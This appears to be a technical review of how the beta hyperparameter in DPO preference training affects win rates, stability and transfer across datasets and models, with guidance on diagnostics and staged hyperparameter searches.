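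If win rate depends mainly on KL divergence, then lowering beta and training for longer are two ways of using up the same allowance. This would explain why low-beta runs peak early. Rafailov and colleagues also propose a reason specific to low beta. They treat each token as a decision with a value, Q, and calculate the value of a partial response as

beta × log(sum of exp(Q / beta) over possible next tokens).

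As beta approaches 0, the value of a partial response approaches the largest Q-value of any single next token. One token that never occurs in the data can then determine that value if its Q-value is overestimated. The paper offers this as an interpretation and doesn't test it separately.

Each setting used only one seed, and a win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about three points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the position of any single peak. The same paper found a similar rise and fall for DPO with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogues. The decline may appear at higher betas for short summaries than for chat, because reaching a given margin in a shorter text requires a larger change per token.

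Later work on larger models is consistent with a limit on useful training but tests it less directly. With beta held fixed, the Olmo 3 team saw performance rise and then fall as it added preference pairs. Mahadik and colleagues found that scores after 20% to 30% of an epoch helped predict the final ranking of settings. This suggests that the lowest betas they tested did not regularly lead at first and then collapse. But their main grid went no lower than 0.01, and a ranking can stay the same while every run declines.

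### Epochs in the open recipes

Zephyr, Tülu 2 and the first OLMo model all ran DPO for three epochs at a stated beta of 0.1. Several 2025 and 2026 experiments, including those by Pan and colleagues and by Mahadik and colleagues, ran only one. Fewer epochs don't necessarily mean less training. Three epochs on UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts amount to about 192,000 pairs, while one epoch on the dataset that Mahadik and colleagues used covers about 260,000 pairs without repeating any.

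After Zephyr's release in 2023, some people described the model as overfitted. Interconnects called the label premature but understandable, because training on UltraFeedback kept raising scores on chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval. Over three epochs, Zephyr's MT-Bench scores changed only by amounts that researchers often treat as noise. MT-Bench therefore showed no harm to chat quality from longer training, but it was a weak test for such harm.

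For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, the first epoch raised the AlpacaEval win rate by about 5 points and the second by another 4. The third added only a little, and the team kept it "for mostly vibes reasons". The shrinking gains fit the idea that preference pairs lose influence quickly at a beta of 0.1. However, the final win rate was 95.1%, so the third epoch had little room to show an improvement.

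GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback and also judged the benchmarks. Interconnects described this as a form of contamination that is hard to measure. A model could keep raising its scores on such benchmarks by learning to write responses that GPT-4 rates highly, even after people had stopped noticing any improvement.

### Two tests of training length from 2026

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognize which of two legal answers the retrieved documents better support. They ran DPO on Ministral 8B with LoRA, using 2,540 pairs and batches of 16. Accuracy, the share of 373 held-out pairs for which the model gives the better answer a higher probability, was 56.8% before training. They changed one setting at a time from a default of three epochs, a learning rate of 2e-5 and a beta of 0.1.

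| Setting changed | Accuracy at each value |
|---|---|
| Epochs | 1: 69.8%; 2: 72.5%; 3: 73.7% |
| Learning rate | 5e-6: 70.5%; 2e-5: 73.7%; 5e-5: 72.1%; 1e-4: 69.4% |
| Beta | 0.01: 70.1%; 0.05: 71.8%; 0.1: 73.7%; 0.2: 72.9% |

The first epoch improved results by 13 points, the second by 2.7 and the third by 1.2. A fourth epoch lowered accuracy on a separate validation set by 0.5 points, a drop that could easily be noise. Each score in the table has a standard error of more than two points, so most neighboring values are hard to tell apart.

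The epoch comparison used only a beta of 0.1, and the beta comparison used only three epochs, so we can't conclude anything about how beta and the number of epochs interact. Franzone and colleagues attribute the lower score at a beta of 0.01 to the model forgetting how to follow instructions. If they are right, one epoch at 0.01 might have done better than three, but they didn't test this.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of epochs together in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2 in batches of 128, so an epoch was 52 updates. Their two losses are variants of DPO that account for how strongly people preferred a response and how uncertain preferences are for each prompt. The advantage-only loss applies the uncertainty scale before subtracting the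 strength term, and the whole-residual loss applies it afterwards. The table shows win rates, as judged by a reward model, on 224 prompts against an ordinary DPO model trained for two epochs.

| Learning rate | Advantage-only, 1 epoch | Advantage-only, 2 epochs | Whole-residual, 1 epoch | Whole-residual, 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 54.7% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 60.3% |
| 2e-6 | 56.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 53.1% |
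| 5e-6 | 55.4% | 54.7% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The second epoch raised the win rate in three cases and lowered it in three. The 95% confidence intervals extend more than six points in each direction, and each setting had one seed, so the grid shows no clear effect of training length. It also shows no sign that a second epoch does more harm at a higher learning rate. The base value of beta was 0.05 in every run, so the grid can't show whether longer training is riskier at a lower beta. 104 updates may also be too few for a late decline to appear.

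### Which kinds of instability depend on beta?

"Instability" refers to several problems, and beta doesn't affect them all in the same way. The late decline in win rate has the strongest evidence of a link to beta, because the 2024 experiments varied beta while keeping the model, data and learning rate fixed, and the pattern appeared at several model sizes.

In the controlled beta sweep by Liu and colleagues, Tülu 2 and Qwen2 also produced degenerate text, each only at the lowest value tested. These were single runs, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

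β-DPO, a 2024 method that recalculates beta for each batch, provides less direct evidence. Khorasani and colleagues used it as a baseline, with a starting beta of 0.05. Their version raises beta by 0.01 for each nat that the batch's average margin is above a running average, and lowers it by the same amount for each nat below. A shortfall of 5 nats therefore lowers beta to its minimum of 0.001. After 150 updates on HelpSteer3, the β-DPO version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct won 8.6% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on 400 prompts. On AlpacaEval, its answers averaged 8,445 characters, compared with 2,148 for DPO.

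Such long, poor answers suggest the text had broken down. Unstable beta values are a plausible cause, but β-DPO also leaves out a fifth of each batch, so the comparison doesn't isolate beta. The same method did well on HelpSteer2 with the 1-billion-parameter model, winning 57.6% of comparisons.

The evidence suggests that the learning rate causes gradient spikes. Franzone and colleagues saw spikes at a learning rate of 5e-5 on pairs that test whether the model should decline to answer, with beta fixed at 0.1. Kruzhilov's controlled comparison shows that beta changes the typical size of gradients, and that a low-beta run can have the larger gradients late in training, but the change was gradual over several epochs, without sudden jumps.

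Whether beta affects variation between seeds is the least settled question. Pollanen reported unusually high variance near a beta of 0.006, but on only a handful of test items. In their legal study, Franzone and colleagues trained three seeds on a revised version of their data, all at a beta of 0.1, and got accuracies of 71.6%, 71.9% and 72.7%. That 1.1-point spread is small, but it is wider than the 0.8-point gap they found between betas of 0.1 and 0.2. Khorasani and colleagues trained three earlier versions of their method with two seeds each, also at a single base beta, and the win rates against DPO differed by at most 0.7 points between seeds. A proper test would need several seeds at each of several betas, scored on a large benchmark.

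## Does the best beta carry over to other data, models and tasks?

Engineers often take beta from someone else's recipe, which works only if the best value changes little between datasets, models and tasks. In two sets of experiments, training the same models on different preference data changed the best beta. Switching models on the same data changed it less, although the best learning rate changed a great deal.

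### Close pairs and distant pairs

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of Anthropic's dialogue data. In the original, the two responses in a pair are often close in quality. For the other, they kept each chosen response but replaced each rejected one with a response from a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B model, which they expected to be clearly worse.

One study trained Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters for one epoch at several fixed betas, with a default learning rate of 5e-7. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. When the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of similar responses, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered its win rate from 42% to 33%. On pairs whose responses differed more, raising beta tended to increase the win rate. With an equal mix of the two kinds of pairs, the win rate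 changed less regularly with beta.

Wu and colleagues think this happens because close pairs are informative, so a low beta helps by letting the model change more. In their view, the responses in distant pairs are easy to tell apart, and the model overfits to these pairs when beta is low.

Suppose people choose the better response 60% of the time in close pairs and 99% of the time in distant ones. By the margin formula, a model trained at a beta of 0.1 needs a log-ratio margin of 4 nats to match the rate for close pairs and 46 nats to match the rate for distant ones. Raising beta to 0.5 cuts the 46 nats to 9. Labels on close pairs also tend to conflict, which limits how far the margin can grow. Labels on distant pairs mostly agree, so beta and the length of training play a larger part in limiting the margin.

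An unsuitable learning rate can't easily explain the reversal. If 5e-7 was too low for the higher betas, it should have lowered their win rates on both kinds of pair.

A bigger concern is that a Pythia model wrote all the new rejected responses in the distant pairs. These responses resemble what the models in training would write, so DPO may have made the models less likely to write in their usual style. A low beta would allow more of this damage. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a wide quality gap from the effect of rejecting a model's own style. Rejected responses of equally poor quality from an unrelated model would have been a useful control.

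Another experiment in the paper varied the share of distant pairs, with ordinary DPO at a fixed beta as the baseline. The baseline's win rate was 50.2% with 10% distant pairs, 50.6% with 20%, 48.0% with 30% and 29.2% with 40%. Distant pairs can evidently do harm, but the sudden drop at 40%, after three similar results, could also come from one failed run. The baseline used only one beta, so these figures don't show whether a higher value would have prevented the drop.

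*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones may have little effect. Wu and colleagues changed only the rejected responses, so that finding would suggest similar results on their two datasets. But the 2025 study kept beta at 0.1, so it could have missed an effect that appears only at other values.

### Swapping one preference dataset for another

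Hugging Face's 2024 comparison of Zephyr and OpenHermes changed the model and the data together, so it can't show which of them affected the best beta. Mahadik and colleagues changed only the preference data, replacing Dolci-Instruct with UltraFeedback. They started from the same Qwen3 SFT models and repeated the nine shared combinations of learning rate and beta.

They then took the best setting on each dataset and looked up its normalized regret on the other dataset, where 0 is the best of the nine settings and 1 is the worst. The table shows the best settings by overall score, with the learning rate first and beta second.

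| Qwen3 model | Best on Dolci-Instruct | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret of the Dolci setting on UltraFeedback | Regret of the UltraFeedback setting on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

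For the two largest models, the best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other. Someone who tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on Dolci-Instruct and reused the result on UltraFeedback would have done better with any of the other eight settings. Regret doesn't measure how much quality would be lost, because it depends only on the range of scores within each grid. Each setting had only one training seed, but chance is unlikely to have produced such a complete reversal in both models.

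The table doesn't locate the best beta for either dataset, because every winning beta was the lowest or highest value tested and values beyond it might have done better. If performance has a single peak as beta varies, the best value is below 0.02 on Dolci-Instruct and, for the four larger models, above 0.02 on UltraFeedback. The results therefore support the direction of the change better than its size, and the best values could differ by more or less than the fourfold gap between 0.01 and 0.04. On UltraFeedback, the best learning rate was also the highest tested at every model size, and a higher rate might have favored a different beta.

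The datasets also differ in size, so one epoch took about 2,031 updates on Dolci-Instruct and about 469 on UltraFeedback. With AdamW, the total distance a model can move depends roughly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, this product is about 0.0020 for the best Dolci setting and 0.0019 for the best UltraFeedback setting. The higher learning rate on UltraFeedback may simply have made up for the shorter run.

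Run length is a less convincing explanation for the change in beta. A shorter run gives a model less time to move, which should favor a lower beta if anything. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same best learning rate on both datasets, yet its best beta was higher on UltraFeedback. Something about the pairs themselves may explain the difference, although the regrets for that model are small enough that it could be noise. Response length is one possibility, since a given beta allows less change per token in longer responses. Mahadik and colleagues cut off Dolci sequences at 4,096 tokens and UltraFeedback sequences at 2,048, but these are only upper limits.

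The results don't fit the rule that pairs of answers far apart in quality need a higher beta. The developers of Olmo 3 built Dolci-Instruct by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's, which should often produce a wide gap in quality. UltraFeedback has no such fixed pairing. By that rule, the higher beta should have been best for Dolci-Instruct, but the lower one was. Either the rule doesn't extend beyond small Pythia models, or other differences between the datasets outweighed it.

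### Moving to another size or family

Settings can also fail to carry over between models trained on the same data. Mahadik and colleagues took each Qwen3 model's best overall setting from the nine shared runs on Dolci-Instruct and checked its regret at the other sizes. The best setting for the 0.6-billion-parameter model was also the best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but its regret was 0.997 on the 4-billion-parameter model, almost the worst possible, and 0.287 on the 8-billion-parameter model. A setting therefore doesn't necessarily carry over better to a model closer in size.

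These failures come from the learning rate, because all five winning settings had a beta of 0.01. Combining the size and dataset tests gives the regret of four settings on Dolci-Instruct for two of the models:

| Learning rate, beta | Regret for Qwen3 4B | Regret for Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-6, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 2e-6, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 4e-6, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

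With beta fixed at 0.01, doubling the learning rate from 2e-6 to 4e-6 took the 4-billion-parameter model from the best result to almost the worst. Raising beta to 0.04 at that learning rate barely helped. The 8-billion-parameter model did fairly well at the higher learning rate with a beta of 0.01 but gave its worst result with a beta of 0.04. A higher beta therefore doesn't reliably make up for a high learning rate.

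The full rankings of the nine settings show a similar pattern. For the overall score, the rank correlation between the two smallest models was 0.93, but their correlations with the larger models were all negative, from −0.25 to −0.78. The larger models didn't agree well with each other either, with correlations of 0.67 between 4 and 8 billion parameters, 0.23 between 4 and 14 billion, and −0.02 between 8 and 14 billion. On the chat benchmarks alone, the correlations among these three models were higher, from 0.48 to 0.82.

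Models of similar size from different families can also rank the settings in nearly opposite orders:

| Qwen3 model | Llama model | Rank correlation over nine settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.67 |
| 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | −0.67 |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.40 |

With only nine settings, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so a value of −0.40 could easily arise by chance, and −0.67 is borderline. More persuasive evidence is that the best setting for Llama 3.2 3B, a learning rate of 4e-6 and a beta of 0.01, was nearly the worst for Qwen3 4B.

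Here too, the two models had the same best beta but differed in learning rate. Since 0.01 was the best beta for seven of the eight models, beta looks easier to carry over between models than the learning rate. However, the grid's narrow range could hide differences below 0.01.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports opposite results for Olmo and Gemma, so the model can still matter. Only the Olmo model had gone through SFT, so the stage of training may matter as much as the model family.

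### Three narrow tasks

Narrow tasks could need different betas from general chat, but the available sweeps are weaker evidence of this than their headline results suggest. In the legal study by Franzone and colleagues, accuracy rose from 70.1% at a beta of 0.01 to 73.7% at 0.1 and was slightly lower at 0.2. But they measured accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench, a general, non-legal benchmark of answer pairs that tests whether a model prefers answers supported by the supplied documents. About two fifths of the training pairs were legal, and the rest came from the same benchmark.

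The results for the best and worst betas differ by about 13 of the 373 test pairs. That is a little more than one standard error if the results are independent, although comparing the two models pair by pair could be more precise. The sweep is weak evidence that 0.1 works better than 0.01, and it doesn't show whether 0.1 or 0.2 is better.

The accuracy also doesn't measure the quality of generated text, because the test only compares the total log-probabilities of two ready-made responses. These totals favor short responses. Before DPO, the model chose correctly in 82% of question-answering pairs that tested conciseness, but in only 28% of those that tested completeness.

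Franzone and colleagues think a beta of 0.01 made the model forget how to follow instructions, and they cite its worse results on conciseness. Those results could also have worsened because the model lost some of its original preference for short text, which had helped it on the conciseness pairs. A chat model trained at the same beta might not get worse in the same way.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tested a much smaller model on paraphrase detection, which means deciding whether two questions have the same meaning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on about 283,000 question pairs. They then ran DPO once per beta at a learning rate of 5e-6, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one.

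| Beta | Accuracy on 40,430 development examples |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.72% |
| 0.2 | 89.75% |
| 0.5 | 89.69% |

A beta of 0.2 scored best, but the three scores differ by at most 0.06 percentage points, or about 24 examples. The standard error of each score is about 0.15 points, so the sweep shows no difference between the three values. The SFT model that DPO started from scored 89.87%, higher than all three. In a later experiment with the same learning rate and a beta of 0.2, DPO reached 90.05% after further training, so training length or the choice of checkpoint seems to have mattered more than beta.

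The loss in the paper also explains why beta would have little effect. It has no reference model:

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × (log P(correct label) − log P(wrong label))).

With only two labels and a beta of 1, this is exactly the ordinary SFT loss. Other betas change how strongly the loss weighs examples the model already classifies correctly, but they don't control the model's distance from a reference model. If the code matches the formula, the sweep provides almost no evidence about beta in ordinary DPO.

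Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, trained Mistral 7B Instruct to rewrite intensive care nursing notes in a clear, standard format. Their 21,210 preference pairs ranked expert-checked GPT rewrites above the model's own rewrites and the original notes. They used TRL's default beta of 0.1 and trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 5e-7.

DPO lowered the average perplexity of the notes, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict, from 15.3 to 14.0. The standard deviation across notes was about 3, more than twice that drop, so a comparison between betas would have to use paired tests on the same notes, as Fan, Sun and colleagues did when comparing the model before and after DPO.

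Even a reliable difference in perplexity would be a poor reason to choose 0.05 over 0.1, because predictable text can be wrong. In one example, the DPO model wrote that a patient's oxygen setting had come down from 60% to 50%, although the original note never mentioned 60%. Expert ratings of accuracy would be a better basis for choosing beta on this task.

### When might a higher beta help?

A higher beta may work better on data that a model can separate easily, but this hypothesis needs more testing. The direct evidence comes from small Pythia models and one artificial dataset, and the comparison between Dolci-Instruct and UltraFeedback is evidence against it. SmolLM3 fits the hypothesis better, since its developers also paired a strong model's answers with a weak model's and found that a beta of 0.1 worked best, though they used a different loss.

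A better test could use Jiang and colleagues' split of UltraFeedback into six parts, sorted by how much the two responses differed. Repeating their runs at several betas and learning rates would keep the source of the responses and the number of updates the same. The test would still need a separate measure of quality, because two responses can differ greatly in wording and be equally good.

The legal sweep used a learning rate of 2e-5, forty times the 5e-7 common in chat recipes. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a beta of 0.01 might have done better at a lower learning rate.

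Response length is a more specific reason to expect a higher best beta. In 715 of the 940 legal training pairs, one response declined to answer and the other attempted to. The refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the attempted answers roughly 100. A 90% preference at a beta of 0.1 requires a margin of 22 nats. If half of that comes from an 11-token refusal, each of its tokens must change by about 1 nat, a factor of 2.7 in probability. At a beta of 0.01, each token would have to change by 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000.

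This could explain why 0.01 did worse in the legal sweep, even if legal tasks themselves don't need a higher beta. It also fits the choice of 0.5 for short Reddit summaries and the need for a beta of 1.0 in *Antislop*, where each preference concerned a single token. None of these experiments varied only response length, but length is easy to check before reusing a beta. A value chosen for long chat answers is probably too low for a task where the responses are labels, refusals or single sentences.

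## Which measurements can guide the choice of beta?

A beta copied from another recipe may not suit a new model or dataset, so engineers usually have to compare a few runs of their own. Training software automatically logs a loss and a reward margin for each run, but neither is comparable between runs with different betas. Benchmark scores are a better guide, and scores from partly trained models are often good enough to rule out the worst settings.

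### Reading a reward margin

Two public model cards show why reward margins can't be compared directly across values of beta. Both describe Zephyr-style models with seven billion parameters, trained for three epochs with batches of 32 pairs and a learning rate of 5e-7. The final reward margin on held-out pairs is 3.80 for *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.083* and 4.11 for *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.2*. Dividing each margin by beta gives log-ratio margins of about 46 and 21 nats, so the first model moved more than twice as far from its reference model on these pairs, despite its smaller reward margin. The runs started from different SFT models, so the comparison illustrates the arithmetic but isn't evidence about the effect of beta.

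Both cards omit beta from their lists of training settings and give it only in the model's name. The logs can be used to check that value, because the logged reward for a response is beta times the change in its log-probability. Between update 100 and the end of the first run, the average reward of the chosen responses fell by 5.09 and their average log-probability fell by 61.3 nats. The ratio is 0.083, which matches the name. For the second run, the ratio is 0.200. The same calculation on a training log from the released Zephyr model would show which of that model's two documented betas was used.

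Held-out loss can be misleading even within a single run. In the run with a beta of 0.083, it fell to 0.475 near the end of the first epoch, then climbed to 0.698, slightly above the 0.693 of an untrained model. While the loss climbed, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, meaning those with a positive margin, rose from 77% to 79%. The loss probably rose because the margins on the other pairs became more negative, and the loss on those pairs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the margin.

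### Equal losses, different models

The loss depends only on the product of beta and the log-ratio margin. As Kruzhilov points out, a margin of 100 nats at a beta of 0.01 gives the same loss, 0.313, as a margin of 50 nats at a beta of 0.02.

The same thing happened in real training runs. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on UltraFeedback for six epochs with plain SGD, using four seeds per setting. One setting used a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 1e-3, and the other used a beta of 0.02 and a learning rate of 5e-4. Beta times the learning rate is the same in both, so the first updates are equally large. The loss fell faster at first with a beta of 0.02, because each nat of margin lowers the loss more. But pairs also lose their influence sooner at 0.02, which let the runs at 0.01 catch up. After the first epoch, the two validation losses never differed by more than about 0.005.

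| Measure at the end of training | Beta 0.01, learning rate 1e-3 | Beta 0.02, learning rate 5e-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.81 nats | 0.28 nats |
| Length-controlled win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| Raw win rate | 41.5% | 61.4% |
| IFEval, strictest score | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as judge. The two runs' win rates differ by 14 points, far more than the variation between seeds, but an engineer watching only the loss would have considered the runs equivalent.

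Kruzhilov compared three other pairs of runs, with one seed each, keeping the product of beta and the learning rate the same within each pair. On HelpSteer3, at betas of 0.05 and 0.1, the validation losses differed by at most 0.003 while the KL divergences differed about tenfold. With a three-billion-parameter Ministral model on UltraFeedback, at betas of 0.01 and 0.03, the losses differed by at most 0.009 and the KL divergences differed six- to eightfold. On Anthropic's dialogues, at betas of 0.005 and 0.015, the losses differed by up to 0.03, so matching the product doesn't guarantee matching losses. This matching method is also specific to SGD, but the ambiguity in the loss exists with any optimizer.

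Kruzhilov's rescaled loss removes the ambiguity by subtracting 0.693 from the loss and dividing the result by beta, which is easy to do with an existing log. The UltraFeedback runs then score −17.2 at a beta of 0.01 and −8.6 at 0.02. These losses are comparable, but they don't necessarily measure quality. The run at 0.01 looks twice as good on this scale, although its win rate was 14 points lower.

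Kruzhilov's other diagnostic has the same limitation. It is the loss on held-out pairs, calculated with beta fixed at 1 and without the reference model so that every run is on the same scale. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, this loss was lowest at betas of 0.0025 and 0.003, where the models had also moved furthest from the reference. Both measures track how far a model has moved toward the labels, but only a benchmark can show whether the movement helped.

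### Choosing by validation loss or reward accuracy

Mahadik and colleagues tested how well validation loss works for choosing settings. For each Qwen3 size, they took the run with the lowest loss on 1,300 held-out pairs and looked up its normalized regret. The average regret was 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, 0.50 on the fixed tests and 0.53 overall, so the selected runs scored, on average, about halfway between the best and the worst. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the run with the lowest loss was the worst on the chat benchmarks.

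To check whether the different betas were the cause, Mahadik and colleagues also ranked the learning rates separately within each beta. They did the same with reward accuracy, the share of training pairs with a positive log-ratio margin. Multiplying a margin by a positive beta can't change its sign, so reward accuracy is comparable across betas. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the overall benchmark score.

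| Qwen3 model | Low validation loss, all runs | Low validation loss, within each beta | Reward accuracy, within each beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Holding beta fixed made validation loss a much better guide only for the largest model. Each beta was tested with only a few learning rates, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but neither measure was reliable across model sizes.

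Reward accuracy worked almost perfectly for the two smallest models and failed for the rest, probably because accuracy on the training pairs rises as the model fits them more closely, which favors high learning rates. High rates suited the small models, but the larger ones did best overall at lower rates. Accuracy also ignores the size of the margins, so it doesn't show when a model has moved too far. In the Mistral sweep by Liu and colleagues, accuracy on held-out pairs was still rising at the beta where the win rate fell.

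Validation loss did better in Mahadik and colleagues' preliminary search. The trials with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.16 on the fixed tests and 0.39 on the chat benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the lowest-loss trial was the best of 19 on the fixed tests but 16th on chat. These regrets aren't directly comparable with those from the grid, because the search used different SFT models and a much wider range of betas, which may have included more settings that were bad by any measure. If so, validation loss may be good enough to discard failed runs but not to choose among good ones.

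### Do different judges prefer the same settings?

Chat scores depend on the judge, so Mahadik and colleagues had both Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct and Gemma 4 31B score the same answers. They compared how the two judges ranked the nine shared settings by average score on the four chat benchmarks. The rank correlation was between 0.90 and 0.98 for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. That model's answers may differ too little between settings for a judge to rank them reliably, so a model this small is a poor stand-in when tuning a larger one for chat.

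The judges agreed less on individual benchmarks. Their correlation was only 0.45 on MT-Bench for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.57 on Elo for the 8-billion-parameter model. Averaging several benchmarks therefore makes the choice of beta less dependent on the judge, although it doesn't remove a bias that both judges share.

AlpacaEval 2 scores need care because several of the beta sweeps on chat models rely on them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the nine settings ranked almost identically on the other three chat benchmarks, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95. AlpacaEval's correlations with those three were all negative, from −0.17 to −0.42. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the format may be responsible, since the AlpacaEval judge outputs a single token with no explanation, but they didn't test this separately. On the two smaller Llama models, AlpacaEval's results agreed with the others. Excluding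 AlpacaEval didn't change the winning setting for Llama 3.1 8B, but a team using only AlpacaEval could have chosen a different one.

### Ranking runs before they finish

Benchmarks are more useful for tuning if their scores on partly trained models predict the final ranking. Mahadik and colleagues scored a checkpoint every 200 updates and compared the ranking at each checkpoint with the final one. After 600 of about 2,031 updates, the rank correlations for the overall score were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the leader at that point also finished first.

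With Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the setting that finished best was already ahead after 400 updates. With Llama 3.2 1B, the setting that was ahead after 400 updates had a final regret of 0.145, and the one that finished best first moved ahead after 1,400 updates.

Rankings taken during training don't always move steadily closer to the final ranking. On UltraFeedback, the chat ranking for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking after 96 of 469 updates, so dropping the weaker runs at that point would have been almost the same as dropping runs at random. After 144 updates, the correlation was 0.72.

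In these runs, the learning rate decayed over the full length of training. A shorter run with its own complete schedule would have a much lower learning rate at the same update, so the ranking of beta values might differ. It is safer to start every run on the full schedule and pause it at the early checkpoint. Early scores may also overstate how well a very low beta will finally perform, since such runs can peak early and then get worse.

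### A search in stages

These results suggest the following search, which varies beta and the learning rate together:

1. Start nine runs that combine three betas with three learning rates, centered on a recipe for similar data and response lengths. Pause them after 30% of training and score them.
2. Train the best three to the end.
3. Repeat the best two with a new seed.
4. If the winner has the highest or lowest beta or learning rate tested, extend the grid in that direction.

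Based on the totals that Mahadik and colleagues report for Qwen3 8B on Dolci-Instruct, each full run took roughly 105 H100 GPU-hours, and scoring one checkpoint took roughly 3, including both judges.

| Stage | Training | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Nine runs to 30% | 280 GPU-hours | 27 GPU-hours |
| Best three to the end | 222 | 9 |
| Best two with a new seed | 210 | 6 |
| Total | 712 | 42 |

Training all nine to the end, with the same two repeats, would take about 1,190 GPU-hours, so pausing saves more than a third. The saving may not be worth the trouble on a smaller dataset such as UltraFeedback, where nine complete runs of the same model took only 169 GPU-hours of training.

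The best way to rank chat models trained with different betas is by their average score on several chat benchmarks, with each fixed test checked separately for losses. If two of the top models score about the same, the one with the lower KL divergence per token is the safer choice because it has changed less from the reference model.

The search can still miss the best setting. Early rankings were least reliable for the 14-billion-parameter model, so with large models it makes sense to keep four or five runs after the first stage. With models below about a billion parameters, a chat ranking from one judge may be meaningless. A coarse grid can also miss good settings, since a twofold change in learning rate moved Qwen3 4B from its best result to nearly its worst. Extending the grid takes a lot of compute, as a fourth beta at all three learning rates would add about 93 GPU-hours for the first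 stage alone.

### Comparing DPO with other methods

Tuning also matters to researchers who use DPO only as a baseline, because a poor beta for DPO can make a new method look better than it is. In the Llama 3 8B sweep by Qu and colleagues, scores at betas of 0.1 and 0.01 differed by 10.5 points, far more than many new methods gain over DPO. For example, Pan and colleagues report that Pre-DPO improved length-controlled win rates by 2.5 points on average. They tuned the DPO baseline with 15 runs per model, and the gain would mean little if they had left beta at 0.1 instead.

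Tuning only the new method also gives it an advantage from luck. Suppose a method has 15 equally good settings, and each score has an independent random error of 1.1 points, about the standard error that Qu and colleagues report. The best of the 15 scores will be about 1.9 points too high on average. A baseline with a single run doesn't have this upward bias, so a fair comparison needs a similar number of runs for each method.

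Because Pre-DPO trains the model twice, Pan and colleagues also compared it with DPO trained for two epochs. The longer DPO runs reached 11.0% with the Llama 3.2 3B base model and 35.2% with the instruct model, while Pre-DPO reached 12.5% and 39.3%. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. However, the paper lists only one tuned DPO setting per model, so the two-epoch runs probably reused the beta chosen for one epoch. A higher beta might have improved the longer runs and narrowed the gap.

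Studies that compare datasets face a similar problem. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) asked which prompts are most useful for DPO. For each prompt, they generated five responses, scored them with a reward model and calculated the preference variance, which is high when some responses are clearly better than others. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on either the half of the prompts with the highest variance or a random half. The main runs all used a beta of 0.1, a learning rate of 5e-7 and two epochs.

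On two datasets, UltraFeedback and a set of Chatbot Arena conversations, the high-variance half gave both models a higher length-controlled win rate, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. The standard errors are one to two points, so the consistent direction of the differences is stronger evidence than any single difference.

The fixed beta could have biased this comparison. Guo and colleagues paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, so high-variance prompts probably produced pairs that differed more in quality. If such pairs need a higher beta, as the *β-DPO* experiments suggested, then a beta of 0.1 may have favored the high-variance half. An ablation at a second beta, such as the one Guo and colleagues include at 0.01, is a sensible way to test for this. It needs no new data selection, because a separate reward model chooses the prompts independently of beta.

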